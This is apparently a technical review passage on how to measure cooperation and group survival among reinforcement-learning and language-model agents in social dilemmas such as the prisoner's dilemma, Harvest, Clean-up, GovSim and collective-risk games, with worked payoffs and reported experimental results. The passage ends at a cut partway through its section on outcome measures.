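# Measuring cooperation and group survival in populations of learning agents

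## Learning agents, social dilemmas and what group survival means

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly than if everyone cooperates. In overfishing, for example, each boat profits from a larger catch, but the fish run out if the whole fleet takes more. For about a decade, computer scientists have placed learning agents in simulated social dilemmas to find out whether the agents come to cooperate and whether the group survives. Some of these agents are small neural networks that learn from reward, and others are large language models that read a description of the situation and write down what they will do. With both kinds, researchers need to measure cooperation and survival, and the usual score in machine learning, the reward one agent has collected, measures neither.

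### Reinforcement learning with several agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each step it observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes, and its return is the total reward it collects over a run. In training, researchers often discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

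Q-learning, a standard algorithm, works as follows. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. Suppose it takes that action, receives reward r and lands in a new state s′. It then revises the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the newest evidence, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks at random to keep exploring. For a single agent with finitely many states and actions, these estimates provably converge to the best achievable values under certain conditions on α, as Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) note in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*.

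The standard model for several agents is the Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of the next state once all agents have acted, and a separate reward function for each agent. The agents' joint actions change a shared world, but each agent collects its own reward. *Beyond the Matrix* (Hertz, Koster and colleagues, 2024) describes a common arrangement in which each agent's policy is a separate neural network that starts out random and gradually shifts towards whatever earns that agent more.

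The convergence proof does not apply when several agents learn at once, because each agent's environment then includes the others, whose policies change as they learn. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) describe how one player's learning appears to the other as a non-stationary environment, where the same action stops having the same consequences.

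### The prisoner's dilemma in numbers

The smallest social dilemma has two players, A and B, who each cooperate or defect. In the version below, the left number in each cell is A's payoff and the right number is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A earns more by defecting in both cases, and the same holds for B, so two selfish players end with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

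Leibo and colleagues use four letters for the payoffs: R, the reward for mutual cooperation (here 3); P, the punishment for mutual defection (1); T, the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5); and S, the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector (0). A game of this form is a social dilemma if it meets these conditions:

- R > P, or 3 > 1: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
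- R > S, or 3 > 0: a player would rather cooperate with a cooperator than with a defector.
- 2R > T + S, or 6 > 5: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R (greed, 5 > 3) or P > S (fear, 1 > 0), or both.

The condition on 2R matters for measurement. If T were 7 instead of 5, two players who took turns defecting while the other cooperated would average 3.5 a round each, more than the 3 they get from constant cooperation. They would earn more while cooperating only half the time, so ranking pairs by cooperation rate would put the lower-earning pair first.

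The prisoner's dilemma contains both greed and fear, while the stag hunt, another two-player game, contains only fear. In the stag hunt, a player gains nothing by defecting on a cooperator and defects only from worry that the other player will. The stag hunt still meets every condition on the list, so the list is somewhat wider than the plain definition of a social dilemma.

The same payoffs can be used to calculate how each agent's environment shifts as the other learns. Let q be the probability that B cooperates. A then expects 3q from cooperating and 1 + 4q from defecting. If both agents begin by choosing at random, q is one half, so A expects 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, and learns to defect. B faces the same payoffs and learns to defect too. As q falls towards zero, the value of defection to A falls from 3 to 1. Each agent earned an average of 2.25 a round under random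 play but earns only 1 after both have learned, even though each responded correctly to what it saw.

Repeating a social dilemma can support cooperation, since a player can answer defection with defection and cooperation with cooperation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that the infinitely repeated game has stable cooperative solutions, but that agents which each optimise their own reward have trouble reaching them.

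### Common-pool resources and public goods

Most work on group survival uses dilemmas with more than two players and a shared stock. A common-pool resource is a stock, such as a fishery, pasture or aquifer, that anyone can draw on and that shrinks with use but may regrow. An agent keeps all of what it takes, while everyone shares the loss of future regrowth. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) simulates such a resource, with agents gathering apples that grow back faster when more apples are left nearby.

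With a public good, by contrast, agents give something up to supply a benefit that everyone enjoys, including those who contributed nothing. In Clean-up, a game that Du and colleagues describe, apples grow in an orchard only while agents keep a river clean enough. Agents earn reward by eating apples, and cleaning takes time away from eating, so each agent earns more if others do the cleaning.

Some public goods require a minimum total contribution. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave six players 40 units each and let them contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 a round.

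### Agents that learn from reward and agents that read

The players in that game were language models, which adapt differently from the learners described so far. A reinforcement learner's network changes over thousands or millions of training steps. In the usual experiment with language-model agents, the network stays fixed for the whole game, so a model can adapt only by responding to changes in the text it is given. In each round, Huynh and colleagues gave every player the rules, the full record of past contributions and a request for the next one.

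Models may not adjust their contributions to the level of risk. Four of the five models that Huynh and colleagues tested contributed roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk. When the researchers asked in separate calls which strategy had the higher average payoff, several models answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but their contributions hardly changed.

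Language models can also learn from reward, so the distinction is between ways of adapting rather than types of agent. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several models this way, updating their weights after play in three two-player dilemmas. The models initially tended to cooperate but became greedy in all three games. Cooperation in an off-the-shelf model is therefore weak evidence that it will still cooperate after its owner trains it to earn more reward.

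A single agent can also adapt in both ways, by changing its weights during training and by responding to the history it sees within a game. Weis and colleagues trained small sequence models, networks that read the history of play, on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy, without being told which. The agents learned to work out during a game which kind of opponent they faced, and they came to cooperate. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies or told the agents who their opponent was, training ended in mutual defection. Experimenters who report that agents adapted therefore need to say whether the weights changed or only the history the agents could see.

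### Two meanings of group survival

Researchers use "survival" for two outcomes, and one can occur without the other. Resource survival is whether and how long the shared stock stays above its collapse level. Member survival is whether and how long the agents stay alive or active.

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) measure survival by the resource alone. Survival in GovSim, their simulated commons, is the number of months the stock stays above 5 units out of a possible 100. *Theory of Scene*, a 2026 paper that reuses GovSim, applies the same measure but reports it as a percentage of a 12-round limit. No agent can starve in the standard game, so there is no member survival to measure.

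Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, added that possibility. Five language-model agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven units a round. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and one that cannot cover the gap leaves the game for good. If the lake collapses, the run ends early. In the most abundant version, the lake can yield 50 units a round indefinitely, and the agents need 35 in total. When agents in this version had no power to make laws, at least one was still active in the last round in 72.5% of the 40 runs, but the group reached that round with no agent having starved in only 52.5%. In the other eight runs that reached the last round, the lake lasted but at least one agent starved.

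A group can also fail while its resource stays healthy if its members take too little. Under Rehm's rules, suppose each of the five agents takes only five units from a full lake of 100. The remaining 75 units regrow to 100, so the stock never declines. But each agent is two units short every round and drops out once its savings are gone. A measure that tracked only the water level would give this group a perfect score until the last member left.

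Scarcity can bring the two outcomes into conflict. In Rehm's harshest version, the lake's capacity falls until it can yield only 28 units a round, enough for four agents but not five. Unless savings or a treasury make up the difference, the group must lose either a member or the lake. How member survival is defined then matters morally. Rehm's stricter score counts a run as a success if it lasts the full number of rounds and nobody starves, even if the agents have voted a member out. When Rehm turned on the models' extended reasoning and let them make laws, 11 of 40 runs in this version met that standard, all by removing members.

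### Why one agent's return is a poor guide to the group

When an agent learns alone, a rising return means that it is getting better at its task, but in a group it may mean that the agent is getting better at taking from the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, an agent that earns 5 gets the highest possible payoff while its partner gets nothing.

In the threshold game, ranking players by return can even put first the player whose refusal to contribute made the group miss its target. Suppose six players start with 40 units each, five contribute 20 and the sixth contributes none. The pool of 100 falls short of the target, which brings a 90% risk of catastrophe. The free rider keeps 40 units with probability 0.1, an expected payoff of 4, while each contributor expects 2. If the sixth player had also contributed 20, all six would have kept 20 for certain. Huynh and colleagues prove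 more generally that, unless catastrophe is certain when the target is missed, whoever contributes less within a given game has the higher expected payoff, whether or not the group reaches the target.

Adding up everyone's returns solves only part of the problem, because the total doesn't show how the returns are divided. A pair scoring 5 and 0 has a total of 5, close to the 6 of a pair scoring 3 and 3, even though one member of the first pair got nothing. Perolat and colleagues concluded that no single number adequately tracks a group with mixed motives, and they reported several. Their results also support the warning about learning. At the low point of training, their apple-gathering agents collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when moving at random.

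### Norms, moral rewards and moral constraints

Researchers have tried to make groups more cooperative by giving them standards of conduct. These enter an experiment in different places.

A norm is a standard of behaviour that most of a population follows and expects others to follow. For Du and colleagues, a norm also requires agents to share a pattern of sanctioning. In Clean-up, for example, a population would have a norm if its members took turns cleaning the river and penalised anyone who skipped a turn. Because a norm is a property of the population, a prompt telling each language model to be fair is an instruction rather than a norm. Whether a norm results depends on what the agents then do and expect of one another.

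A moral reward is a term added to an agent's reward that rewards acts that follow a moral principle or penalises acts that violate it. For example, subtracting 3 from the payoffs above whenever an agent defects on a cooperator lowers the temptation payoff from 5 to 2. This is below the 3 for mutual cooperation, so greed disappears. Fear remains, because an agent that expects defection still does better by defecting. With this penalty, cooperation has the higher expected payoff only if the agent thinks its partner will cooperate more than half the time. An evaluator comparing such agents with selfish ones has to score both on the original payoffs, or the penalty will distort the comparison.

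A moral constraint limits which actions an agent may take, or how often, regardless of the reward they would bring. For example, a rule might remove the option to defect after any round in which the partner cooperated. A moral reward, by contrast, can stop working when the payoff for defecting rises. If the temptation payoff goes from 5 to 10, a penalty of 3 for defecting still leaves 7, and the agent goes back to exploiting cooperators.

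### The order of an evaluation

The evaluator first chooses a dilemma, which determines what counts as cooperation, such as limiting one's catch in a fishery or doing the cleaning in Clean-up. The evaluator then picks the measures, preferably before seeing any results, and decides whether "survival" will refer to the resource stock, the group's members or both.

The cooperative baseline is the best result the group could reach if its actions were chosen jointly for a stated group objective. The selfish baseline is the result when agents pursue only their own reward in the same environment. In the prisoner's dilemma above, with total payoff as the objective, the cooperative baseline is 3 per agent per round and the selfish baseline is 1. Two agents that flip coins earn 2.25 each, which is more than 60% of the way from the selfish baseline to the cooperative one. A researcher who doesn't compare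 results with random play could therefore mistake random behavior for a fairly cooperative population.

To test a norm or moral rule, researchers run the same environment with and without it, hold everything else fixed, and repeat each condition enough times to separate an effect from luck. They then have to consider what else could have produced the result. Huynh and colleagues, for example, included games with no risk of catastrophe, where contributing could only lower the contributor's own payoff. Four of their five models contributed anyway. Rewriting the prompt in neutral language made no difference, but most of the models contributed less when the prompt stated that only the player's own payoff mattered.

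## Choosing a social dilemma and checking that it is one

We can only measure cooperation in a task where agents have some reason not to cooperate. When every agent earns the most by doing what is best for the group, purely selfish agents would score just as well as cooperative ones, so a high total reward shows only that the agents are good at the task.

Designers can misjudge whether a game is a social dilemma. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, examined Externality Mushrooms, a game for five agents. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives a reward of 2, split equally among all five agents. The eater therefore gets 1 from red and only 0.4 from green. However, eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green also gains when others eat the extra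 green mushrooms. Willis and colleagues found that agents were generally better off with policies that favoured green. Agents that trained in the full group from the start ate almost nothing but red and received little reward, so their apparently selfish behaviour was a failure to learn what was best for themselves.

### What each kind of dilemma tests

| Kind of game | The cooperative choice | What it mainly tests | How a group fails |
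|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated matrix game | Playing the cooperative move | Responses to a partner's past moves | Both players defect |
| Public good | Paying to supply something everyone uses | Willingness to bear a cost others can avoid | Nobody supplies the good |
| Common-pool harvesting | Taking less than one could | Restraint, and foresight about regrowth | The stock runs out |
| Collective-risk dilemma | Contributing towards a joint target | Agreement on who pays enough, and response to risk | The group misses the target and may lose everything |

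Repeated matrix games take little compute to run, and the evaluator knows every payoff in advance. But agents don't have to learn how to cooperate in them, because cooperation is a single move. Leibo and colleagues built two richer games. In one, two players gather apples and can knock each other out with a beam, and in the other, two wolves hunt together. Both reduce to a prisoner's dilemma when written as a two-by-two payoff table. Yet one manipulation encouraged cooperation in the apple game and discouraged it in the hunt, so a matrix game could not have represented both.

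Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, distinguish games in which agents must give up reward to provide something from games in which they must hold back. Lack of skill affects the results differently in the two. Their version of Clean-up starts each episode with slightly too much waste for any apple to grow, so a group that never learns to clean earns nothing, whether or not its members are selfish. In Harvest, their apple-gathering commons, unskilled agents leave apples unpicked, which can look like restraint.

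Whether a game is a social dilemma can also depend on the number of agents. Willis and colleagues trained selfish agents in a version of Harvest and gradually added more. Groups of two to four kept their total harvest high, but groups of five to seven stripped the trees. In a larger group, an agent that picks an apple bears a smaller share of the regrowth lost as a result.

The collective-risk dilemma adds a contribution threshold and a risk of catastrophe for groups that miss it. A group that falls just short faces the same risk as one that contributed nothing, and its members have less left to lose only because of what they contributed. The evaluator can change the risk without changing any other rule, so the game is well suited to testing whether agents respond to the stakes.

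### Reading a Schelling diagram

A Schelling diagram is a graph for checking whether a game with many players is a dilemma. The horizontal axis gives the number of other agents that cooperate. One line plots an agent's payoff if it also cooperates, and a second plots its payoff if it defects. Hughes and colleagues used these diagrams for learned policies because a full payoff table becomes unwieldy beyond two players.

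In an example public goods game, five players hold 10 units each, and each player either puts all 10 into a pot or keeps them. The experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally among all five. If k of the others contribute, a contributor receives 2 × 10(k + 1)/5, or 4(k + 1). A defector keeps its 10 units and also receives 4k.

| Other contributors (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
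| Contributor's payoff | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Defector's payoff | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 26 |

A player always gains 6 units by defecting, because a contributor gives up 10 and gets back only 4. Yet each player gets 20 if everyone contributes and 10 if nobody does. The game involves both greed, since a player gets 26 instead of 20 by defecting when all the others contribute, and fear, since a player gets 10 instead of 4 by defecting when none of them do.

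The table also shows the minimum viable coalition size, Du and colleagues' term for the smallest number of cooperators at which each does better than if everyone defected. Here it is three, because two contributors get 8 each, less than the 10 they would get under universal defection, while three get 12 each. Any of the three would still gain 6 by dropping out, so a viable coalition is not necessarily stable.

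In other games the lines cross, so the better choice depends on how many others cooperate, and a failure to cooperate may have little to do with greed. *Statistical discrimination in learning agents* (2021) describes a six-player stag hunt in which each player either paddles or flails. When three of the other five paddle, a player averages about 800 by paddling and 490 by flailing. A selfish player who expected three others to paddle would paddle too, so one who flails may doubt that enough others will paddle. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) includes a game about clearing snowdrifts in which an agent does best to clear the snow if nobody else will and to free-ride if somebody else does. Agents may fail there because they cannot settle who should clear the snow.

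A Schelling diagram treats each agent's choice as binary and assumes that payoffs depend only on that choice and the number of cooperators. It can therefore mislead if agents differ in skill or position, or if partial cooperation is common.

### Labelling policies as cooperative or selfish

In the public goods game, each player makes one choice, which is either cooperative or selfish. In a game that lasts hundreds of steps, a single action can't be classified this way on its own. Picking an apple does little harm in a full patch, but picking the last one ruins the patch. An agent that walks away from a dirty river may be free-riding, or it may have finished its turn at cleaning.

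Leibo and colleagues therefore apply "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies. They measure a behaviour that comes in degrees, such as how often an agent fires its beam at a rival, and set two cut-offs. Policies below the lower cut-off count as cooperative, those above the higher one count as defecting, and those in between get neither label.

To draw a Schelling diagram, researchers need both cooperating and defecting policies. Hughes and colleagues obtained them by changing the environment. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas, which forced those agents to cooperate. In Clean-up, they removed some agents' ability to clean and encouraged the rest with a small group reward. Willis and colleagues took defectors from selfish training and cooperators from training in which agents shared rewards. Both kinds of their agents cleaned the river in Clean-up, but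 the cooperators usually started when pollution was lower.

A prompt can assign a language model the role of cooperator or defector. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) built versions of Clean-up and Harvest with hidden rules that agents must discover, and filled all five seats with copies of GPT-6-Luna. Some prompts said that the agent cared about the whole group, and others that it cared only about its own score. The researchers tested every number of cooperators from zero to five. In Harvest, defectors earned more whatever the others did, so both fear and greed were present. Clean-up had greed but no fear, because a lone cooperator earned more than a member of an all-defecting group. Apples grow in Clean-up only if someone cleans.

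That result may not carry over to other versions of Clean-up. In the version Willis and colleagues used, at least two agents must clean at once to reduce the pollution, and the group's total jumps when a second cooperator joins. An evaluator who changes the map, the number of players or the definition of cooperation should redraw the diagram.

Intuitive labels can also be wrong. Perolat and colleagues compared agents that tagged their rivals with a beam and agents that left them alone. In one of their diagrams, replacing another agent that tags with one that does not lowered everyone else's returns, so labelling the peaceful agents as cooperators would have reversed the labels. Tagging probably helps because a tagged agent is out of the game for a while and cannot pick apples, which leaves more to regrow.

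### Measuring the strength of a dilemma

Games that pass the check can still differ greatly in how hard it is to get selfish agents to cooperate. The self-interest level measures this difficulty. Suppose agents agree in advance to keep a share s of their rewards and divide the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest s at which every agent prefers to cooperate. A level near 1 means a little sharing is enough, while a low level means agents must give away most of their rewards.

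In the five-player game above, contributing costs an agent 6 and gives each of the other four players 4. After sharing, the agent's net gain from contributing is

−6s + (1 − s) × 16/4 = 4 − 10s

which is positive only if s is below 0.4. The players must therefore give away more than 60% of their rewards. If the experimenter multiplied the pot by 4 instead of 2, the level would be 0.8, although defecting would still pay at every point on the diagram. With ten players and a multiplier of 2, the level falls to 0.2. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), which introduced the measure for simpler games, reports that difficulty does not always rise with group size: it depends on how the players affect one another and on which transfers they may make.

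Games played over time rarely allow such a calculation, so Willis and colleagues estimated the level by training. They started with selfish agents and lowered s in steps, training further at each one. They chose the largest s at which the group's total was not statistically worse than the best they measured. In seven-player Harvest, the average total was 208 at s = 0.46, 295 at 0.33 and 540 at 0.29, so the level lies between 0.29 and 0.33. For Clean-up, it lies between 0.25 and 0.29. In Externality Mushrooms, sharing rewards did not raise the total, which was an early sign that the game was not a dilemma.

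These estimates depend on the learning algorithm as well as the game. Groups also learned to cooperate at slightly higher values of s when the researchers started from agents that had only played alone. The published levels are therefore conservative, since they describe how much sharing it took to get agents with selfish habits to cooperate.

### The GovSim fishery

In the GovSim fishery of Piatti and colleagues, five language-model agents share a lake that starts with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then fish at the same time. They then learn what each agent took and can talk to each other. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to a maximum of 100 tons. A run lasts twelve months unless the stock falls below the collapse level of 5 tons.

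If the current stock is h, the sustainability threshold is the largest total catch x for which 2(h − x) is at least h. It equals half the stock, so from a full lake the group can take 50 tons a month, or 10 tons per agent. If each agent tries to take 12 tons, the lake drops to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and the agents empty it in the third.

Whether this is a dilemma depends on which policies are compared. Say a restrained agent takes a tenth of the lake each month and a heavy fisher takes a fifth. In the first month, when the lake is full, heavy fishing brings 20 tons and restraint brings 10. Over the year, five restrained agents land 120 tons each. If one of them switches to heavy fishing, the lake shrinks by a fifth every month and the switcher lands only a little over 90 tons. If the other four are heavy fishers, however, the fifth agent lands about 12 tons over the year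 with restraint and 20 with heavy fishing, so with these two policies the fishery contains fear but no greed.

Greed can appear later in a run if the agents know when it ends. Suppose everyone takes a tenth of the lake and one agent takes a single extra ton. From the next month on, the lake is 2 tons smaller, which reduces that agent's catch by 0.2 tons a month and the whole group's by 1 ton a month. If the agent does this in month eight, with four months left, it gains 1 ton and loses 0.8, while the group gains 1 and loses 4. If it does this in month one, it gains 1 ton and loses 2.2.

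An agent trying to maximize its own long-run catch therefore has no reason to overfish early if its partners show restraint. When a group empties the lake in the first month, as happened with several of the 2024 models, its members may have expected the others to overfish, ignored future catches or misunderstood the rules.

### Telling selfishness from other failures

An evaluator can find out which explanation applies by testing the skills separately. Piatti and colleagues gave each model four sets of 150 problems. One set tested the basic dynamics of the simulation, and another asked for a sustainable catch without group interaction. The other two asked for the threshold, one telling the model that everyone would take an equal amount and the other leaving it to form beliefs about the others. On the test without group interaction, no model chose a sustainable amount more than about 30% of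 the time. Scores on that test accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models. This correlation does not prove that poor understanding caused the collapses, because more capable models probably both score higher and survive longer. But it is hard to blame selfishness alone when models also fail without a group.

Agents can also know the rules without using them. In the Harvest game of Guo and colleagues, each colour of apple pays most at one stage of ripeness. By the end of the fifth and last trial, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each knew 76% of the payoffs. Claude Opus 5.5 picked 72% of its apples at the best stage, compared with 37% for DeepSeek. Failure to use the rules may not fully explain this gap, because an agent that waits for an apple to ripen may lose it to another agent.

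In Clean-up, a fall in the number of cleaners can mean free-riding or division of labour. Guo and colleagues distinguished the two by looking at how much the whole team cleaned. Teams of GPT-6-Sol cleaned noticeably less in the fifth trial than in the second and earned less, which suggests free-riding. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 cleaned almost as much as before and maintained their returns, which fits division of labour.

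### An energy commons with controls

Another approach is to vary how scarce the resource is while keeping the agents and their instructions fixed. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) gave four copies of a model a shared energy reserve for 24 rounds. Each agent had a surplus by day and a shortage at night. It could store energy, donate some to the reserve, cut its own demand or draw from the reserve. The prompt told each agent to keep its own service running and warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everyone. The agents could not communicate and did not know how long the run would last.

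If the agents stored their whole surplus and cut nothing, together they would need 11 kilowatt-hours from the reserve each round. The reserve held up to 60 kilowatt-hours and started at 30, the level at which it renewed fastest. The researchers changed only the renewal rate to set the ratio of demand to peak renewal at 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. The ratio of 0.8 was a control condition with abundant energy, and at 1.0 demand equaled the most the reserve could renew in a round.

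Each run's score was its reserve gap, the average proportion by which the reserve fell short of the level at which it renews fastest. Each figure below is a mean over ten runs.

| Demand ÷ peak renewal | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

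The same prompt produced almost no depletion in either control, so the prompt alone does not make agents drain a reserve. At a ratio of 1.2, agents nearly emptied the reserve in 29 of the 30 runs. They bore the consequences themselves, as over 93% of the backup energy they had to take from the grid came in the second half of the run.

The depletion was avoidable, since a policy that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed for the whole group left no reserve gap in any condition. They also computed what agents would do if each maximised only its own service. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, these selfish agents also preserved the reserve, but at 0.90 they depleted it about as much as the language models had. Selfishness alone therefore does not explain the depletion, though selfishness combined with short-sightedness could. The researchers say that limited planning, a partial grasp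 of renewal and failed coordination would all produce the same pattern in their data. Giving the models more reasoning effort at a ratio of 1.2 cut Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but did not significantly change the other two models' gaps.

Much the same pattern would appear if every agent followed a simpler habit of always requesting exactly the energy it lacked. The reserve would hold roughly steady or grow in both controls and decline in both scarcity conditions, even though no agent was responding to scarcity. Passing the controls is therefore weak evidence that the models understood how the reserve renews.

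### Changing the stakes in the collective-risk dilemma

The six-player collective-risk game of Huynh and colleagues tests more directly whether agents respond to changed stakes. If each player contributes 20 of its 40 units, the pool reaches its target of 120 and each keeps the other 20. If nobody contributes, each expects 40(1 − p), where p is the risk of catastrophe. These payoffs are equal at p = 0.5. At a risk of 0.1, each player expects 36 if nobody contributes, so contributing makes the group poorer and the game is not a social dilemma. At a risk of 0.9, each expects only 4 if nobody contributes.

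Even at high risk, the temptation depends on what the others do. If the other five contribute exactly 20 each, the sixth does best by contributing 20 too. If they contribute 24 each, they fill the pool without the sixth player, who can then keep all 40 units.

The researchers tested five models at eleven levels of risk from 0 to 1. Each game had six copies of one model, and there were ten games per level. They ran 3,950 games, including the variations. The table gives the average total that a player contributed, first under the original prompt and then under a neutral prompt stating that only the player's own final payoff mattered. The last row gives the equal contribution that would have been best for the group.

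| | Original, p = 0 | Original, p = 0.1 and 0.9 pooled | Own payoff, p = 0 | Own payoff, p = 0.1 | Own payoff, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
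| Best for the group | 0 | 0 at 0.1, 20 at 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

In an earlier experiment with the same rules, people responded to the risk, reaching the target in half of their games at a risk of 0.9 and in none at 0.1. Most models contributed about the same amount at every positive risk. This does not prove a fixed habit, because a very cautious player might contribute a fair share even at low risk, but caution cannot explain contributing when there is no risk. With the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at low risk to a fair share at high risk.

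Huynh and colleagues also had single models play with five scripted partners. When the partners always gave nothing, the pool could not reach its target, and when they always gave the maximum, it reached the target without the model's help. In both cases the best response was to contribute nothing, and no model did so. A model might reasonably contribute for a few rounds while it works out what its partners are doing, so contributions made after the outcome was settled are stronger evidence. After that point, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed about 1 unit or less per game, while Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 wasted between 8 and 16. Some of that waste may be due to bad arithmetic, since the prompt did not display the running total.

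Qwen3-235B also shows that a group can fail with little sign of calculated selfishness. In games among its own copies, it contributed 2 units each round until the last, when almost every copy contributed nothing. Only 2% of its groups reached the target, though all would have if each player had repeated its previous move in the last round. It skipped the last contribution as often when the group needed it as when the others' fair shares were already enough. One such player could make a group with no margin miss the target. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target when playing with its own copies, but five of its copies with one Qwen3-235B reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

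## Measuring how far agents cooperate

Researchers measure cooperation either by what the agents did, such as how often they refrained from taking a shared resource, or by what the group obtained, such as its total reward. These measures can give different results. One agent's restraint doesn't help the group if the others take whatever it leaves, and a group can do well because some members keep others away from the resource by force.

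### Cooperation rates and contributions

The cooperation rate is the share of choices that were cooperative. If N agents each make T choices,

cooperation rate = number of cooperative choices / (N × T)

The cooperation rate depends on which actions count as cooperative. In a prisoner's dilemma, the move called "cooperate" counts. In a fishery, an evaluator might count any catch no larger than an equal share of the sustainability threshold.

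The way cooperation rates are averaged also matters when runs can end early. Suppose five agents play ten runs of up to 12 months. In five runs nobody cooperates and the stock collapses in the first month, which gives 25 choices, none of them cooperative. In the other five runs everyone cooperates to the end, which gives 300 cooperative choices. Pooling all the choices gives a cooperation rate of 300/325, or 92%, even though half the runs collapsed in the first month. Calculating a rate for each run and then averaging those rates gives 50%.

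Reporting the cooperation rate for each agent can distinguish groups that have the same overall rate. The overall rate is 50% if half the agents always cooperate and the rest never do, and also if every agent cooperates half the time. The first group contains exploiters, whereas agents in the second may be taking turns. In repeated games, it also helps to report separate rates for choices that follow a partner's cooperation and those that follow a partner's defection, because an agent that reciprocates can have the same overall rate as one that chooses at random.

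When agents can contribute different amounts, researchers usually report the average contribution. In Clean-up, for example, they count the waste that agents remove from the river. However, a larger contribution is not always more cooperative. In the collective-risk game, Grok 4.20 gave far more than an equal share of the target even when there was no risk to avert. The average also doesn't show who contributed. It is the same if six players give 20 units each or if three give 40 each and three give nothing.

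Du and colleagues describe a measure that does not require anyone to label actions in advance. It comes from work on agents that imitate how well others treat them. The niceness of an action is the change it makes to another agent's expected future reward:

niceness = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the other agent's expected reward once the action a is known, and V(s) is its expected reward in state s before the action. A positive value means the action helped. The same definition works for picking apples and cleaning rivers. However, neural networks estimate both quantities, so a badly trained network can make a harmless action look hostile.

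### Punishment given and received

In many of these games, an agent can fine another or remove it from play for a while. Evaluators can count the punishments each agent gives and receives. A raw count depends on how often agents meet, so it is better to divide it by the number of opportunities to punish. In one model that Du and colleagues review, an agent has such an opportunity whenever another agent is within range of its beam.

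Punishment is hard to interpret without knowing who is punished. Agents that mostly punish those who have just overharvested may be enforcing a rule, while agents that punish whoever is nearest to the apples are probably removing competitors. A low punishment rate is just as ambiguous, because agents may have nothing to punish or may be leaving overharvesting unpunished. Evaluators should therefore report separately how often agents punish cooperators and defectors.

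### Four outcome measures

Perolat and colleagues proposed four measures of a group's outcome, each averaged over episodes, and many later studies have used them. In the formulas below, Rᵢ is the return of agent i, N is the number of agents and T is the number of steps in an episode.

Efficiency is the group's total reward, but the paper gives more than one version of it. The text first describes efficiency as the sum of all rewards and then defines it as the average over players. The formula divides the sum by the number of steps instead:

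U = (R₁ + … + R_N) / T

If twelve agents collect 100 apples each in 1,000 steps, the three versions give 1,200 apples in total, 100 per agent and 1.2 per step. They rank groups identically if all groups are the same size and play for the same time. The rankings can differ when a run ends early. Five agents who empty a lake of 100 tons in one month catch 100 tons per month played, while a group that fishes sustainably for a year catches 50 tons per month. Dividing each group's total catch by the 12 months planned gives about 8 and 50, which puts the groups in a more sensible order. Other researchers use "efficiency" to mean a share of the best achievable total, so readers have to check which measure a study reports.

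Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

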